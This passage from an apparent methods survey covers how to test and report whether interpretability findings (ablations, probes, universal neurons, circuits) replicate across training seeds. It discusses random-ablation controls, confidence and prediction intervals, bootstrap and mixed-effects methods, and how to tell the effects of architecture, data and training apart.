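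In Xu's seed 42, removing the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, a total of 0.366. Removing all four together lowered it by 0.692, so the individual effects add up to just over half of the joint effect.

Redundant units can make the same concept look different across seeds. Suppose the anchor run has one medical unit, and deleting it raises the loss on medical text by 0.30. A replicate has two units, either of which can do the same job alone. Deleting one of them has almost no effect, so the replicate seems to have no medical unit that matters, although it has two. Best-partner matching makes this mistake likely because it pairs the anchor run's unit with only one of the two.

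A simple remedy is to remove larger and larger groups of parts, in an order fixed beforehand, and compare the whole curves. In Pythia 410M, Xu reduced accuracy on repeated-token examples from 3.7% to 0.85% by removing three heads, to 0.10% by removing eight, and to zero by removing eleven. If two replicates reach the same low point after different numbers of heads are removed, they probably spread the same function over different numbers of parts. Amplifying a part is also informative, because a backup that becomes active only after a part is removed can't mask the effect of amplification.

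### Why one random ablation is not enough

Removing any eleven heads might harm a model, so the damage from removing a circuit only means something in comparison with random heads. Xu drew one random set for each of three models, always from the same layers as the circuit and with the same number of heads per layer. Later, Xu drew eight more sets. Accuracy on the repeated-token examples was:

| Model | Nothing removed | First random set | Mean of eight further sets | Range of those eight |
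|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, removing the first random set of heads made the model almost nine times as accurate. Xu tried to trace this to particular heads and found no consistent explanation. Someone who had tested only this set might have concluded that these layers contain heads that suppress copying. Removing another random set left accuracy at 0.65%, which on its own might have suggested that random heads matter nearly as much as the circuit, whose removal lowered accuracy to zero.

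Xu recommends at least five draws when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one draw adequate when the effect is small. But a single draw can't show whether the effect is usually small. One draw would have been enough for OLMo 1B but badly misleading for Pythia 1B, and nothing about the models made this obvious in advance.

The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. In Pythia 1B, removing the circuit left accuracy lower than removing any of the nine random sets did. If the circuit's heads were no different from the others, this would still happen one time in ten. It takes 19 random sets to bring the chance down to one in 20, and 99 to bring it down to one in 100.

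Each replicate needs its own control, averaged over many random sets. If the researcher ablates only one random set per run and the standard deviation between sets is 8.2 points, as in Pythia 1B, two identical replicates could easily seem to differ by ten points once the control is subtracted. Averaging 20 sets reduces the control's standard deviation to about 1.8 points. Twenty ablations take far less compute than training even a small replicate, so there is little reason to use fewer.

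Random parts should also be about the same size as the real ones. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of 59 groups of units that seemed to store their network's plans, which lowered the share of puzzles it solved by 57.6 points. Erasing the other 37 groups lowered it by 10.5 points. To compare equal numbers of groups, they also erased a random 37 of the 59, which lowered it by 41.3 points. The number of groups therefore explains about a third of the difference between the first two drops.

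### Universal neurons in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* tests whether the neurons that recur across seeds also matter more to the model. It follows five GPT-2 small models at three checkpoints, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The share of universal neurons at the first checkpoint was already 83% of the share at the last, so most of the rise must have happened before the first checkpoint. The five models have hundreds of earlier checkpoints that could date the rise more precisely. Most universal neurons also stay universal, so a researcher could repeat an ablation through much of training on largely the same neurons.

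Ablating all universal neurons (setting their outputs to zero) substantially changed the model's loss and predicted probabilities, while ablating non-universal neurons had little effect. This was true at every checkpoint and in all the models. Ablating universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

The comparison is hard to interpret, however. The paper describes the control as removing "all non-universal neurons", but only about 2,100 of the 36,864 neurons are universal at the last checkpoint, so this would delete about 94% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers. It's hard to believe that predictions would barely change after that. The control group was probably much smaller, but the paper doesn't give its size. It also doesn't match the groups by layer or weight size. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing them would do more damage than removing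 the same number of ordinary neurons even if being universal made no difference.

A fairer control would pair each universal neuron with a non-universal one from the same layer with a similar weight size, and repeat the draw many times. Even then, the experiment would only show that universal neurons matter as a group. It wouldn't show whether deleting the medical neuron has the same effect as deleting its counterpart in another run, because the study doesn't compare individual pairs.

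### Attention heads that do modular arithmetic

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, report close agreement in intervention effects across seeds. They trained a 48-layer transformer from five seeds to do arithmetic modulo 97, where results wrap around to zero after 96. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on one problem but replaced the head's output with its output on a second problem. If z₁ and z₂ are the model's scores for the answers to the first and second problem, the head's causal score is

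(z₂ − z₁ with the replacement) − (z₂ − z₁ without it).

For example, the problems 5 − 3 and 9 − 2 have the answers 2 and 7. On the first problem, the model might normally give the answer 2 a score of 8 and the answer 7 a score of 1, so the score for 7 minus the score for 2 is −7. If one head's output is replaced with its output from the second problem, the scores might become 5 and 4, a difference of −1. The head's causal score is the change in this difference, −1 − (−7) = 6, so the head carries a lot of the information about which problem the model is solving.

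The causal scores of the top five heads had standard deviations below 0.05 across the five runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the task leads the model to a repeatable solution. They also tried replacing random heads, using random second problems, and intervening at other positions in the sequence. The effect appeared only at the position where the model gives its answer.

This test repeats the procedure in each run rather than carrying heads over from one run to another. Zhang and colleagues write that the same heads "or their architectural equivalents" emerge in each run, so the top head could be in layer 3 in one run and layer 40 in another. They don't report matching heads between runs. They also don't settle which layers the heads are in, since one passage describes layers 16 to 31 as unimportant and another gives a range of roughly layers 4 to 44.

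Picking the top heads in each run also makes their scores more alike. The model has 384 heads. If their scores were drawn at random from the same bell curve in every run, the highest score would vary only about 40% as much between runs as the score of any one head. The text also omits the average scores, and 0.05 would be tiny next to an average of 2 but large next to 0.1. The result still suggests that every run has a few heads with a similar influence on the answer. Modular arithmetic is a very narrow task with a compact solution, so runs probably agree more on it than they would on ordinary text.

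### The Sokoban planner as a worked case

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game's rules. The network has 32 activations for each square of the board in each of its three layers.

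They first located two concepts, the direction in which a box will next leave a square and the direction from which the player will next enter it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. A linear probe trained on the 32 activations for one square predicted both concepts far better than a probe trained on the board alone.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these directions. For each concept, they made 200 puzzles (25 designs, each in eight orientations) with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the correct direction to the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

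| Layer | Player's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The probe vectors clearly do better than the random ones, but the success rates of the random ones can vary widely. Each standard deviation comes from only five random probes. For the player's route in the third layer, the five success rates average 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one of them is about 69% or higher. A study with one random probe could have drawn that one and concluded that random vectors work far better than they usually do.

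The trained probes varied much less, with a standard deviation that rounds to 0.0 in the same case. But all the results in the table come from a single trained network, so only the analysis seed differed between the probes.

Bush and colleagues repeated the test in two networks with different numbers of layers and rounds of computation per move. In the single-layer network, steering the player's route again worked very well, and steering the box's route worked somewhat less well. The result is encouraging for the general claim because these networks differ from the first in more than the seed, but there is only one network of each kind.

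The intervention had different effects in a separately trained network with the original three-layer design. This network isn't strictly a replicate, because it saw coloured pixels instead of symbols, played on larger boards and trained for about eight times as many steps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues report that only the probe for box directions had a strong effect in it, with a success rate of 82.5%, compared with 20.7% for the player's direction. In the network that Bush and colleagues studied, steering the player's route had worked better than steering the box's.

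The seed is probably not the main reason for this reversal. Bush and colleagues tested the player's direction in puzzles where the player first has to walk to the boxes. The other test was an attempt to change single moves throughout ordinary games. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise found a lower score for the units that represent the player's planned path (53.2%) than for those that represent the boxes' (86.3%). They explain that the player's units matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, a condition they didn't filter for. Running both tests on both networks would show how much of the difference remains when the test is the same.

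Taufeeque and colleagues found that individual channels in their main network represent planned moves, where a channel is one of the 32 activations taken across all squares. To test whether this replicates, they looked for such channels in four more networks trained from other seeds. They had labelled the main network's channels by hand, but for the other four they used an automatic rule that accepts a channel if it predicts a future move with an AUROC above 0.95. Against the hand labels, the rule had an F1 score of 73.7% for box and player channels, so it makes a fair number of mistakes even in the main network.

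The five networks had between 28 and 38 channels for planned moves. Four had five channels for moves far in the future, and the other had two. All five also had weights that extend a planned path from one square to the next. This is good evidence that the plan's representation and part of the mechanism that builds it recur across seeds. But Taufeeque and colleagues report interventions only for the main network, so the causal claim hasn't been tested across seeds.

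In the remaining experiment, a researcher would fit new probes in each of the five networks and steer each network on the same 400 puzzles, with the dose set to its own activations and at least 20 random vectors as controls. The researcher would also match the main network's channels to channels in the other networks. Taufeeque and colleagues' search could guide the matching, since it allows for channels that represent a move by a negative activation or store it a square or two away from where it will happen. A plain correlation between channels would miss both kinds of counterpart.

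## How should variation between seeds be reported?

Suppose removing the medical part from five replicates lowers their accuracy on 2,000 medical questions by 12, 9, 14, 2 and 11 points, an average of 9.6. How far to trust that average depends on whether the claim is about these five models, about new questions, or about models that someone else will train.

### Why the run is the unit of evidence

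Testing on more questions measures the effect in one model more precisely, but it doesn't measure how much the effect varies between models. In the anchor run, accuracy fell by 12 points. If the ablation turned 14% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the 95% confidence interval is 10.3 to 13.7 points, which is a fair estimate of the drop on new questions of the same kind. With 20,000 questions, the interval would shrink to between 11.5 and 12.5. Yet accuracy fell by only 2 points in the fourth run, which is outside both intervals.

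For a claim about new training runs, the researcher has only five observations, even after pooling all 10,000 answers. The 2,000 answers from one run all depend on the same weights, so whatever made the ablation weak in the fourth run affected all of that run's answers. If the researcher treated the 10,000 answers as independent, the interval would be about 8.9 to 10.3, and four of the five runs would lie outside it.

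In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and compared training recipes by their scores on 1,000 questions, without first measuring how much scores varied between seeds. The usual error bar for a test of that size is ±3.4 points. When they later retrained one model and changed only the seed, its score moved by 7.7 points, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

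One comparison survived because Kirouane and Petrocheilos used whole training runs as observations. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, and nine trained in two phases averaged 66.7. In a permutation test, they reassigned the labels "reasoning only" and "two phases" to the fifteen models in all 5,005 possible ways and counted how often the difference was at least as large as the real one, which gave p = 0.0008. However, the models also differed in the version of the training data. When they reassigned labels only among models with the same version, just 16 arrangements remained and p rose to 0.125. In small studies, the number of possible arrangements limits how low the p-value can be. With three runs in each group there are only 20 arrangements, so a one-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.05.

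### Ten networks, 45 pairs

Researchers also need to take care when comparing runs with each other, because the same network appears in several pairs. Ten networks form 45 pairs, and each network belongs to nine of them. Suppose nine networks have a similarity of 0.8 with one another, and the tenth has a similarity of 0.4 with all the rest. A single unusual training run then accounts for all nine low similarities, which might be mistaken for a recurring pattern.

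To see how much this matters, write the similarity of runs i and j as

sᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where uᵢ is high if run i resembles other runs more than usual, and eᵢⱼ is specific to the pair. The average over all pairs of n runs then has the variance

4σᵤ²/n + 2σₑ²/(n(n − 1)).

The second term shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but the first shrinks only as the number of runs grows. If most of the variation comes from u, an interval that treats the 45 pairs as independent is about a third as wide as it should be.

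The remedy is to resample runs instead of pairs. The researcher draws ten runs at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed, averages the similarity over the pairs they form, and does this many times. If a run comes up more than once, the researcher must leave out any pair it forms with itself, because a network always matches itself perfectly.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used this method when they transferred directions between 11 language models, including a direction that makes a model refuse requests. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred refusal direction had on average 54% of the effect of the receiving model's own. Resampling pairs gave a 95% interval of 47% to 59%, while resampling models gave 37% to 70%. These were different models rather than replicates, but pairs of replicates share members in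 the same way.

Comparing every replicate with one anchor run has the same weakness as de Varda and colleagues' twelve pairs, which all included the same model. Repeating the analysis with each run as the anchor in turn would show whether the original anchor was unusual.

### Two intervals for two claims

The five effects have a mean m of 9.6 and a between-seed standard deviation s of 4.6. Two intervals can be computed from them:

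- 95% confidence interval for the mean: m ± t·s/√n = 3.9 to 15.3
- 95% prediction interval for a new run: m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n) = −4.4 to 23.6

Here n is the number of runs, and t is a multiplier that corrects for estimating the standard deviation from so few of them. t is 2.776 for five runs and approaches 1.96 as n grows.

The confidence interval gives a range for the average effect over all the runs that this training procedure could produce. It excludes zero, so the data support the claim that removing the medical part lowers accuracy on average. But the prediction interval, which covers the effect in a single new run, includes zero, so the data don't establish that the ablation would lower accuracy in a model another researcher trains.

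Training more replicates narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. If 20 runs had the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would narrow to between 7.4 and 11.8, but the prediction interval would still be −0.3 to 19.5. The prediction interval can't become much narrower than this because the runs themselves differ.

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and that their effects follow a bell curve. Adding runs makes the second assumption matter less for the confidence interval, because averages of many values tend to follow a bell curve anyway, but it matters for the prediction interval however many runs there are. In this example, the value of 2 lies well below the other four, which could be chance or a sign that the effects don't follow a bell curve.

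A cruder prediction interval assumes no particular distribution. If a sixth run comes from the same procedure as the first five, its effect is equally likely to have any rank among the six. It has a one in six chance of being the smallest and the same chance of being the largest, so the observed range, 2 to 14, is a 67% prediction interval. In general, the range of n runs contains the next value with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which reaches 95% only at 39 runs.

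The anchor run needs separate treatment because it isn't a random draw. Researchers usually follow up on a concept because its effect in that run was large. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) contains a similar case from fine-tuning. With one seed, a model's error measure fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 examples. Over three new seeds, the average stayed between 0.0397 and 0.0407.

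If the run with the 12-point fall is the anchor, the other four runs have a mean fall of 9.0 points, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 17.1. Leaving out the anchor gives a fairer test of whether the effect replicates, and the interval still narrowly excludes zero.

### When the outcome is yes or no

Sometimes each run's result is only whether the concept appears. If it appears in a share p of all possible runs, the chance that it appears in all n runs of a study is pⁿ. When it does appear in all n runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, which is 0.05^(1/n).

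| Runs, all with the concept | Lower bound on its frequency |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 59 | 95% |

Finding a medical neuron in five runs out of five is therefore compatible with 45% of training runs having no such neuron.

Even these bounds are too high if they count the anchor run, which contains the concept by definition. For a neuron found in one of Stanford's five GPT-2 medium models, only the other four can test replication, so the lower bound can be at most 47%. The highest possible lower bound is 72% for the ten PolyPythias seeds and 88% for the 25 MultiBERTs.

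If some runs lack the concept, the lower bound is the frequency that would give a 5% chance of at least as many successes as were observed. The bound is 61% for nine successes in ten runs and 39% for seven in ten.

For the opposite case, where something never happens, a common shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the frequency at about 3/n after n trials. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that none of 1,000 reasoning traces from a base model were in Greek, which gives an upper bound of 0.3%. But all the traces came from one trained model, so the bound applies to its behaviour on new questions, not to new training runs. The rule is also inaccurate for small samples. For five runs it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

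A count also hides near misses, since a run with an excess correlation of 0.49 and one with 0.05 both fail a threshold of 0.5. Reporting each run's value along with the count avoids this.

### Resampling runs and questions together

The confidence interval above treats the 2,000 questions as fixed. A claim about new runs and new questions involves both kinds of uncertainty. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues published with their BERT models, handles them together. It starts from a table with one column for each pretraining seed and one row for each test item, filled with the models' scores:

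1. Draw as many seeds as the table has, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Separately draw as many test items as it has, again with repeats.
3. Compute each drawn seed's performance on the drawn items.
4. Average over the drawn seeds.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty.

In symbols, one round computes

θ* = (1/nₛ) Σⱼ (1/nₓ) Σᵢ ℓ(i, j),

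where j goes through the nₛ drawn seeds, i through the nₓ drawn items, and ℓ(i, j) is the score of seed j on item i. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuned versions, the researcher averages over these within every round.

A comparison can be paired or unpaired. An ablation is paired because the intact and ablated models come from the same training run. Each round uses the same drawn seeds and items for both versions and takes the difference, so anything that makes both versions of a run better or worse cancels out. Comparing the effect of an ablation in two architectures is unpaired, so each round uses the same items for both architectures but draws the seeds separately. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference has the opposite sign to the one claimed.

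Giving both architectures the same seed numbers doesn't usefully pair their runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that when models differ in size, the initial weights they get from the same seed have no meaningful relation. The two models might still share a data order, but that probably links their runs only weakly.

#### Gender bias in 25 BERT models

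Sellam and colleagues tried the method on gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of deciding whom a word such as "she" refers to. They measured bias as the correlation between a model's preferences for 60 occupations and the actual shares of women and men in those jobs. A value of zero means the model's preferences have no linear relation to those shares.

To reduce the bias, they swapped gendered pronouns at random in the training text. In one version, they trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on the altered text. In another, they trained 25 new models on it from scratch. They then trained five coreference systems on top of each model.

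| Comparison | What they resampled | Change in bias | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training against original models (paired) | Seeds and occupations | −0.162 | 0.001 |
| New models against further training (unpaired) | Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| The same | Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| The same | Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

The first row is good evidence that further training reduced the bias, from 0.423 to 0.261 on average. This reduction would have been easy to miss with single models, because the original models' bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. When Sellam and colleagues trained 25 coreference systems on each of two original models, the average bias differed by 0.203 between the two models, which is more than the 0.162 reduction from further training. Comparing one original model with one unrelated treated model could therefore easily have made further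 training appear to increase the bias.

The other rows show how much the p-value depends on what is resampled. When only seeds are resampled, training from the beginning looks clearly better than further training. That conclusion would be reasonable for these 60 occupations, but not for occupations in general.

In the last row, resampling only the occupations treats the average over the 25 seeds as exact, which is roughly what an unlimited number of seeds would achieve. The p-value would still be around 0.05, so testing more occupations would help more than training more models. This is unusual, and it happens here because there are 25 models and only 60 occupations.

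#### Too few runs to resample

Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works when the numbers of seeds and items are both large, but five seeds are not many. Resampling the five ablation effects gives averages whose middle 95% lies between 5.6 and 12.6. The t-based interval was 3.9 to 15.3, so the bootstrap interval is only about 60% as wide.

The p-value is even less reliable. All five effects are positive, so no resampled average can be negative, and resampling the runs gives p = 0. Two runs with positive effects would also give p = 0. An ordinary t-test on the five runs gives p of about 0.01. With so few replicates, it's better to calculate one effect per run and use the t-distribution, and to keep the Multi-Bootstrap for larger sets like the 25 BERT models.

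### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model splits the same variation into parts instead of resampling it. For the ablation example, the effect in run s on question x would be

yₛₓ = μ + aₛ + bₓ + cₛₓ,

where μ is the average effect, aₛ is what run s adds on all questions, bₓ is what question x adds in all runs, and cₛₓ is the rest. If these parts are independent and have variances A, B and C, the average over nₛ runs and nₓ questions has the variance

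A/nₛ + B/nₓ + C/(nₛ·nₓ).

Suppose A is 20, B is 400 and C is 1,000, in squared percentage points. With five runs and 2,000 questions, the variance is 4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 4.3, so the standard error is 2.07 points. Doubling the questions lowers the standard error only to 2.04, while doubling the runs lowers it to 1.50. The Multi-Bootstrap estimates the total uncertainty but doesn't give A, B and C separately, so it is less useful for planning a study.

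*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies such a model to game-playing agents, with 30 training seeds for each of two architectures. The model separates real differences between seeds, differences in difficulty between maps, the tendency of some seeds to do better on particular maps, and evaluation noise. Evaluation noise arises because the same agent can get different results on the same map when it picks its moves at random. Before any run started, a plan file fixed the seeds by listing three pilot seeds and a rule for generating the other 27, so nobody could choose favourable ones later.

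A mixed-effects model can also provide a prediction interval for a new run, and it copes well with missing data. In exchange, it usually assumes that each part follows a bell curve. The Multi-Bootstrap doesn't need this assumption, and it's easier to apply to measures that aren't simple averages over items, such as the bias correlation. (The proof covers only averages, but Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for many other measures.)

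Neither method makes up for having too few runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes three seeds as the minimum for splitting variance into parts and warns that the estimated share of each part is then imprecise. It varied the SAE's seed but not the model's. On nine of the 34 benchmark measures it examined, the same SAE variant did best with all three seeds, and on another nine, a different variant did best each time.

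### How many seeds are enough?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos obtained scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three runs were enough to show that the score isn't stable, but too few to estimate precisely how much it varies.

To plan a comparison between two recipes, a researcher can estimate the number of runs per recipe as

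n ≈ 2·((1.96 + 1.28)·σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the between-seed standard deviation and Δ the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With σ = 4.4, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe for their largest single-run effect (6.3 points) and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

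These numbers are much less certain than they look because the formula squares σ. About three seeds per recipe would be enough for the larger effect if the true standard deviation is 2.3, but about 400 would be needed if it is 27.7. A small pilot study can therefore give a poor estimate of how many seeds the main study needs. The figure of 4.4 also comes from fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply to replicates trained from scratch.

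An ablation needs fewer runs because each replicate serves as its own control, which removes the factor of 2 from the formula. With the standard deviation of 4.6 from the invented example, detecting an average fall of 5 points takes about nine runs, and detecting a fall of 3 points takes about 25. Adding two or three runs is sensible when the formula gives a small number, because it treats σ as known.

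The number of runs needed also depends on what the researcher measures. In the same three Greek runs, the median length of the model's reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words. Relative to its average, length varied slightly more than accuracy (7% against 6%), although Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe length as stable and accuracy as noisy. Length is the more useful measure because fine-tuning cut it from about 1,010 words to about 150, and three runs are plenty for an effect that large.

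Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* that accuracy can hide differences between runs. For two-class classifiers, they take the gap between a model's scores for the two classes and compare the distribution of these gaps in one run with the average distribution over many runs. Their measure, the trimming level, reflects the share of test examples one would have to discount before the two distributions become statistically indistinguishable. They also use it to suggest how many runs to train.

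A similar comparison of per-question effects could show that an ablation's effect has the same average in two runs but is concentrated on a few questions in one of them. It would not show whether the most affected questions differ between runs, because a distribution doesn't include which value belongs to which question.

### Runs that split into two groups

Suppose the ablation lowers accuracy by 14 points in seven of ten runs and has no effect in the other three. The mean effect is 9.8 points, although no run has an effect close to that, and the 95% prediction interval (−6.2 to 25.8) mostly covers values that never occur. It's clearer to give the count (seven of ten) and the average effect in those runs (14 points), as it is when a localisation procedure finds nothing in some runs.

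Zhao and colleagues found splits like this by training far more runs than usual, between 80 and 250 per setting. In one experiment, small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order, and the test sentences distinguished between them. Most six-layer models scored 100%, so they had learned the structural rule, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently. An average of 70% could therefore describe many models that are each inconsistent, or a group in which 70% have learned the structural rule and 30% the word-order rule.

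The split also appeared in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Zhao and colleagues gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, then continued training it from 80 seeds on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models scored close to 0% on MMLU because they hadn't learned the answer format, while the other group scored 25% or more. With more than 20% questions, all 80 models were in or near the second group. These runs only approximate independent training because they started from mostly the same weights.

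Zhao and colleagues checked whether the two groups appeared only because answers were scored as right or wrong. The groups remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead (p < 0.001 on Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak). The distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. Replicates with nearly identical loss can therefore fall into two groups on a particular skill, and the same could be true of a concept.

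For its synthetic tasks, one study separately reported the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs. This prevents some wrong conclusions. On a counting task, average accuracy across all runs fell over some ranges of model size, which suggests that larger models were worse. But average accuracy among successful runs kept rising, so the fall came from a smaller share of runs succeeding.

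Most studies of replicates have too few runs to find a second group. If 20% of runs belong to that group, a study with five runs will include none of them 33% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to lower that chance below 5%. In the invented example, the run with an effect of 2 could belong to a second group or be the low end of a single group. Kirouane and Petrocheilos faced the same problem with their score of 68.7, which they thought looked more like an occasional failure than ordinary noise. If they are right, their estimates of 11 to 40 seeds are doubtful, because the formula assumes a bell curve. With so few runs, a plot of the individual values is more useful than a test for two groups.

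### A reporting checklist

- State how many replicates the study used, whether they differ from pretraining onwards or only in fine-tuning, and which runs it excluded under what rule.
- Give the result for every run, and mark the anchor run.
- Give the mean and the between-seed standard deviation, along with the number of test items per run.
- Use a confidence interval for a claim about the average run and a prediction interval for a claim about the next one. State the assumed distribution.
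- For a yes-or-no result, give the count, the threshold and the lower bound on the frequency, leaving out the anchor run.
- For comparisons between runs, give the number of runs as well as the number of pairs, and resample the runs.
- For a bootstrap, state whether it resampled seeds, test items or both.
- If the runs form two groups, give the share in each group and the average within it.

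## What does agreement across seeds show about the architecture?

Suppose that all ten Pythia-160M replicates contain a direction for medical text. Their agreement shows that the direction doesn't depend on the seed, but it doesn't show that the architecture produces it. The ten runs also share their training text, optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights, such as Adam), learning rate and number of steps, any of which could be responsible.

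The phrase "a property of the architecture" is also ambiguous. It could mean that this architecture develops the direction whatever text it trains on, which can't be true if the text never mentions medicine. Or it could mean that other architectures trained on the same text don't develop it, and ten copies of Pythia can't show that.

### Comparisons that separate the causes

A researcher can narrow down the cause by changing one shared condition at a time:

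| Comparison with the original replicates | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Another architecture, same data and optimiser | Whether the concept needs this architecture |
| Same architecture, other data | Whether it needs this training text |
| Same architecture and data, other optimiser or settings | Whether it needs this way of training |
| Same architecture, no training | Whether it needs training at all |

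Each comparison needs several runs per condition. If the concept appears in 70% of runs in each of two conditions, a pair of runs, one from each condition, will differ in whether they contain it 42% of the time. A researcher with only those two runs might wrongly attribute the difference to the condition.

If the concept appears in transformers trained on web text, but not in recurrent networks trained on web text or in transformers trained on computer code, it depends on both the architecture and the data.

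Studies sometimes change more than one condition at once. Bali and colleagues trained their 2-, 4- and 8-layer models on part of one web corpus (C4) and their 12-layer models on more text from another (OpenWebText). A difference in head stability between 8 and 12 layers could therefore come from the depth, the text or the amount of text. Their switch from Adam to AdamW is easier to interpret because the architecture and data stayed the same. The switch made many heads more stable, so a stability score reflects the optimiser as well as the architecture.

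### What untrained networks can rule out

An untrained network is shaped by its architecture and seed, but not by the data or the optimiser. A probe for medical text might still work on untrained networks from every seed, because each word starts with its own random vector and the probe can learn which vectors go with medical passages.

Similarly, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) note in *Contravariance Theory* that untrained networks with good architectures often predict brain activity substantially better than chance, though usually less well than trained ones. It therefore makes sense to run the replication test on untrained networks with different seeds too, and report how much training adds to the agreement.

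Even if the untrained networks lack the concept, the architecture may still matter, because it affects what the networks learn. For example, de Varda and colleagues found a slight preference for certain coordinates in Pythia models. This preference develops mostly during training, but that doesn't show whether the architecture, the optimiser or the text is the main reason for it.

### Two code models that differ in many ways

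In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two language models for programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust. For a concept such as the "for" loop, Wilam collected the neurons that were active whenever the loop appeared, then removed those that were also active when the word "for" appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. The concept fraction is the share of collected neurons that remained.

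Largely the same concepts had high fractions in both models, with rank correlations of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. For both languages, the fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, but at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek.

Wilam calls the ranking "task-determined" and the depth "model-determined", but acknowledges that two models can't show why the depth differs. The models differed in training text, training history, architecture and initial weights, and the design can't separate their effects.

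The earlier studies of replicates make it unlikely that the seed alone explains the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek, which is around 40% of a network's depth. In GPT-2 models, the best match for most neurons and heads in other runs is at a similar depth. However, nobody has tested this with replicates of either code model.

Part of the gap could also come from the measurement. Wilam counts a neuron as active if its output exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, in every layer of both models. If activations grow with depth at different rates in the two models, a fixed threshold could count more neurons as active in different layers of each. Nearly all neurons in Qwen's late layers pass the threshold. Repeating the analysis with a threshold scaled to each layer would show whether the gap remains.

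The label "task-determined" needs similar caution. Both models are transformers with the same type of feed-forward layer, so the agreement could come partly from their shared design. Training a third model with a different design on the same code would help separate the two explanations.

### Networks that learn group operations

Researchers can work out nearly the whole mechanism of small networks trained on mathematics and compare it across runs. A popular task uses groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, where every combination can be undone. The elements of the group S₅, for example, are the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and combining two means doing one after the other.

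The network receives two elements, a and b, and has to predict their combination, ab. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), it trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. The other 8,640 are left out of training, so the network can get them right only by learning the rule.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for any finite group. It relies on what mathematicians call a representation, which assigns each element a a matrix ρ(a) such that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements:

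1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by ρ(c⁻¹) and add up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c = ab.

S₅ has several basic representations. The simplest, called "sign", assigns +1 to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. It only narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 elements. The "standard" representation uses four-by-four matrices and can identify the answer by itself.

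In their main network, Chughtai and colleagues found the standard and sign representations, which together explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the product for the standard representation from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while removing the product for the sign representation raised it only to 0.0009.

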